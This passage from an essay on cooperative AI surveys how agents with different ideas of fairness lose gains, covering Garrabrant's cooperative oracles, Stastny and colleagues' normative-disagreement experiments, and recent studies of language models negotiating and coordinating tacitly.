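So far, agents with different weights have each kept following their own version of the compromise. The losses can be much larger if an agent cooperates less when another seems to be taking too much. Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this kind of caution, building on a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each agent has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The agents choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

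The overlap could easily be empty if agents could choose any fair set. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, an agent has some response that it considers non-exploitative towards itself, and that these responses vary without sudden jumps. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that all agents accept. To find it, the agents need something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets programs reason about each other's behaviour.

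In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players are in a prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation gives each 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each thinks it is entitled to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. To discourage the other from holding out for more, each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must get 0.1 less than 0.8. Both conditions hold with equality when

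*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*),

so each gets about 0.77. Each has asked for an extra 0.1, and together they have lost almost a quarter of the gains from cooperation.

These losses don't become negligible when the disagreement is small, as Alice and Bob's do. If each player claimed the right to cooperate 95% of the time and kept the same penalty rate, each would get 0.88. Halving the excess claim in this way would only halve the loss, from 0.23 to 0.12, whereas halving the difference between Alice's and Bob's weights cuts their waste to a quarter.

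The players could avoid the loss by being more accommodating, but then the outcome may no longer be unique. In another of Garrabrant's examples, player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2, and player 2 is satisfied as long as it cooperates itself. Both accept every outcome from (1, 1), where both always cooperate, to (2, −1), where player 1 always defects. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

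### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

An early experiment showed that agents that learn to cooperate can fail because they learned different ways of cooperating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who train their systems separately and then let them interact. Each developer gives its system a welfare function, which scores outcomes by combining both players' rewards.

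The simplest of their games has two options, Bach and Stravinsky, and both players get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects Bach, and maximising the lower payoff selects Stravinsky. The Nash solution selects between the two with a coin toss that both players can see, which gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). If player 1 follows the first rule and player 2 the second, both get 0 every time. This happens even if neither player retaliates, because their choices don't match.

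Stastny and colleagues compared the Bach and Stravinsky game with an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained separately with LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how the other agent learns, still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, agents settled on different options in different training runs, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

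In a more complex game, two players collect coins on a grid. They must act together to pick up a "cooperation coin", which benefits one of them more than the other. Each can also pick up a "disagreement coin" of its own colour without the other's help. An agent with a utilitarian welfare function maximises the sum of rewards, so it aims for both players to always take the cooperation coin. An inequity-averse agent subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards, so it aims for the player who benefits less to sometimes take a disagreement coin. Both kinds of agent punish an opponent that appears to be defecting. A third kind, the adaptive agent, has access to both welfare functions and checks whether the opponent is following the other one before deciding whether to punish it.

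The scores below run from 0, where cooperation fails completely, to 1, where the players do as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions:

| First player | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequity-averse | Second player adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement was disastrous when the first player was utilitarian and the second was inequity-averse, but harmless when the roles were reversed. The utilitarian first player probably treats the second player's attempts to even things out as defection and punishes them. When the roles are reversed, the inequity-averse player allows the utilitarian an extra coin, which the utilitarian never tries to take. Whether two welfare functions are compatible therefore depends on which player holds which, as well as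 on how far apart they are.

Making the first player adaptive raised the score against an inequity-averse opponent from 0.12 to 0.91. But adaptive agents can be exploited, since an agent that accepts either welfare function will end up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. If each player follows its part of a different equilibrium, neither can get more than it would in whichever of the two equilibria is worse for it. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, they get (2, 1) at best, and coordinating on either Bach or Stravinsky would be better for one player and no worse for the other. Policies that do better than this against a range of opponents can't also be equilibrium policies, so somebody could gain by exploiting them.

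Agents practising ECL, by contrast, can't see what the others do. They can't adapt to another agent's welfare function, but they also can't mistake its behaviour for defection and punish it. If their contributions add up, they are closer to Alice and Bob than to the coin collectors. The danger returns if their actions have to fit together, or if they predict each other's policies well enough to make cooperation conditional on those policies.

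### Bargaining between language models

The agents in the 2021 experiments were small networks, each trained for one game. Recent experiments use general-purpose language models, which nearly always reach a deal but differ considerably in how they divide the gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the level of demand negotiated the quantity and price of a supply contract with a seller who didn't. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases and, ignoring delay, secured 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and the game's discounting for delay reduced the surplus by 21–34%.

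When models negotiated against themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. They all had the same kind of instructions, so they evidently didn't share a rule for dividing the gains. When leading models from different companies negotiated with each other, swapping which company's model was the seller changed the division by 7–18 percentage points. How patient the instructions told each side to be had the largest influence, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in shares. The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, so one can't assume individual rationality in practice.

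Other recent work also finds that models reach deals more easily than they reach good ones. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in price negotiations and found that leading models almost always closed deals but differed in how much of the surplus they obtained. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) plotted the agreements that models reached in 160 tasks. Claude came close to the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of them and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's agreements were both close to the frontier and reasonably equal, as measured by the product of the two parties' utilities. Negotiators can also reach similar totals in different ways. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, people made concessions for the sake of fairness, and agents programmed to maximise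 their expected surplus often refused.

All these negotiators could exchange offers, so they had a chance to notice and repair a disagreement. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) removed that chance. In one of their games, two players separately decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues matched two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The smaller model earned 28.5 on average and its human partner 18.8. The larger model also earned 28.5, but its partner earned 32.0.

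By contrast, giving the models more time to reason brought no clear improvement in tasks where players only had to pick the same answer from a list, and it sometimes made coordination worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option, although the options were in random order. This is weak evidence against the idea that better reasoners will naturally find the same focal point, because these lists offered little to derive, whereas a bargaining solution can be derived from axioms. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better, partly because their answers varied less. Aharon and colleagues warn that models from different families may find different options salient, so copies of one model might settle on a compromise that another developer's model wouldn't think of.
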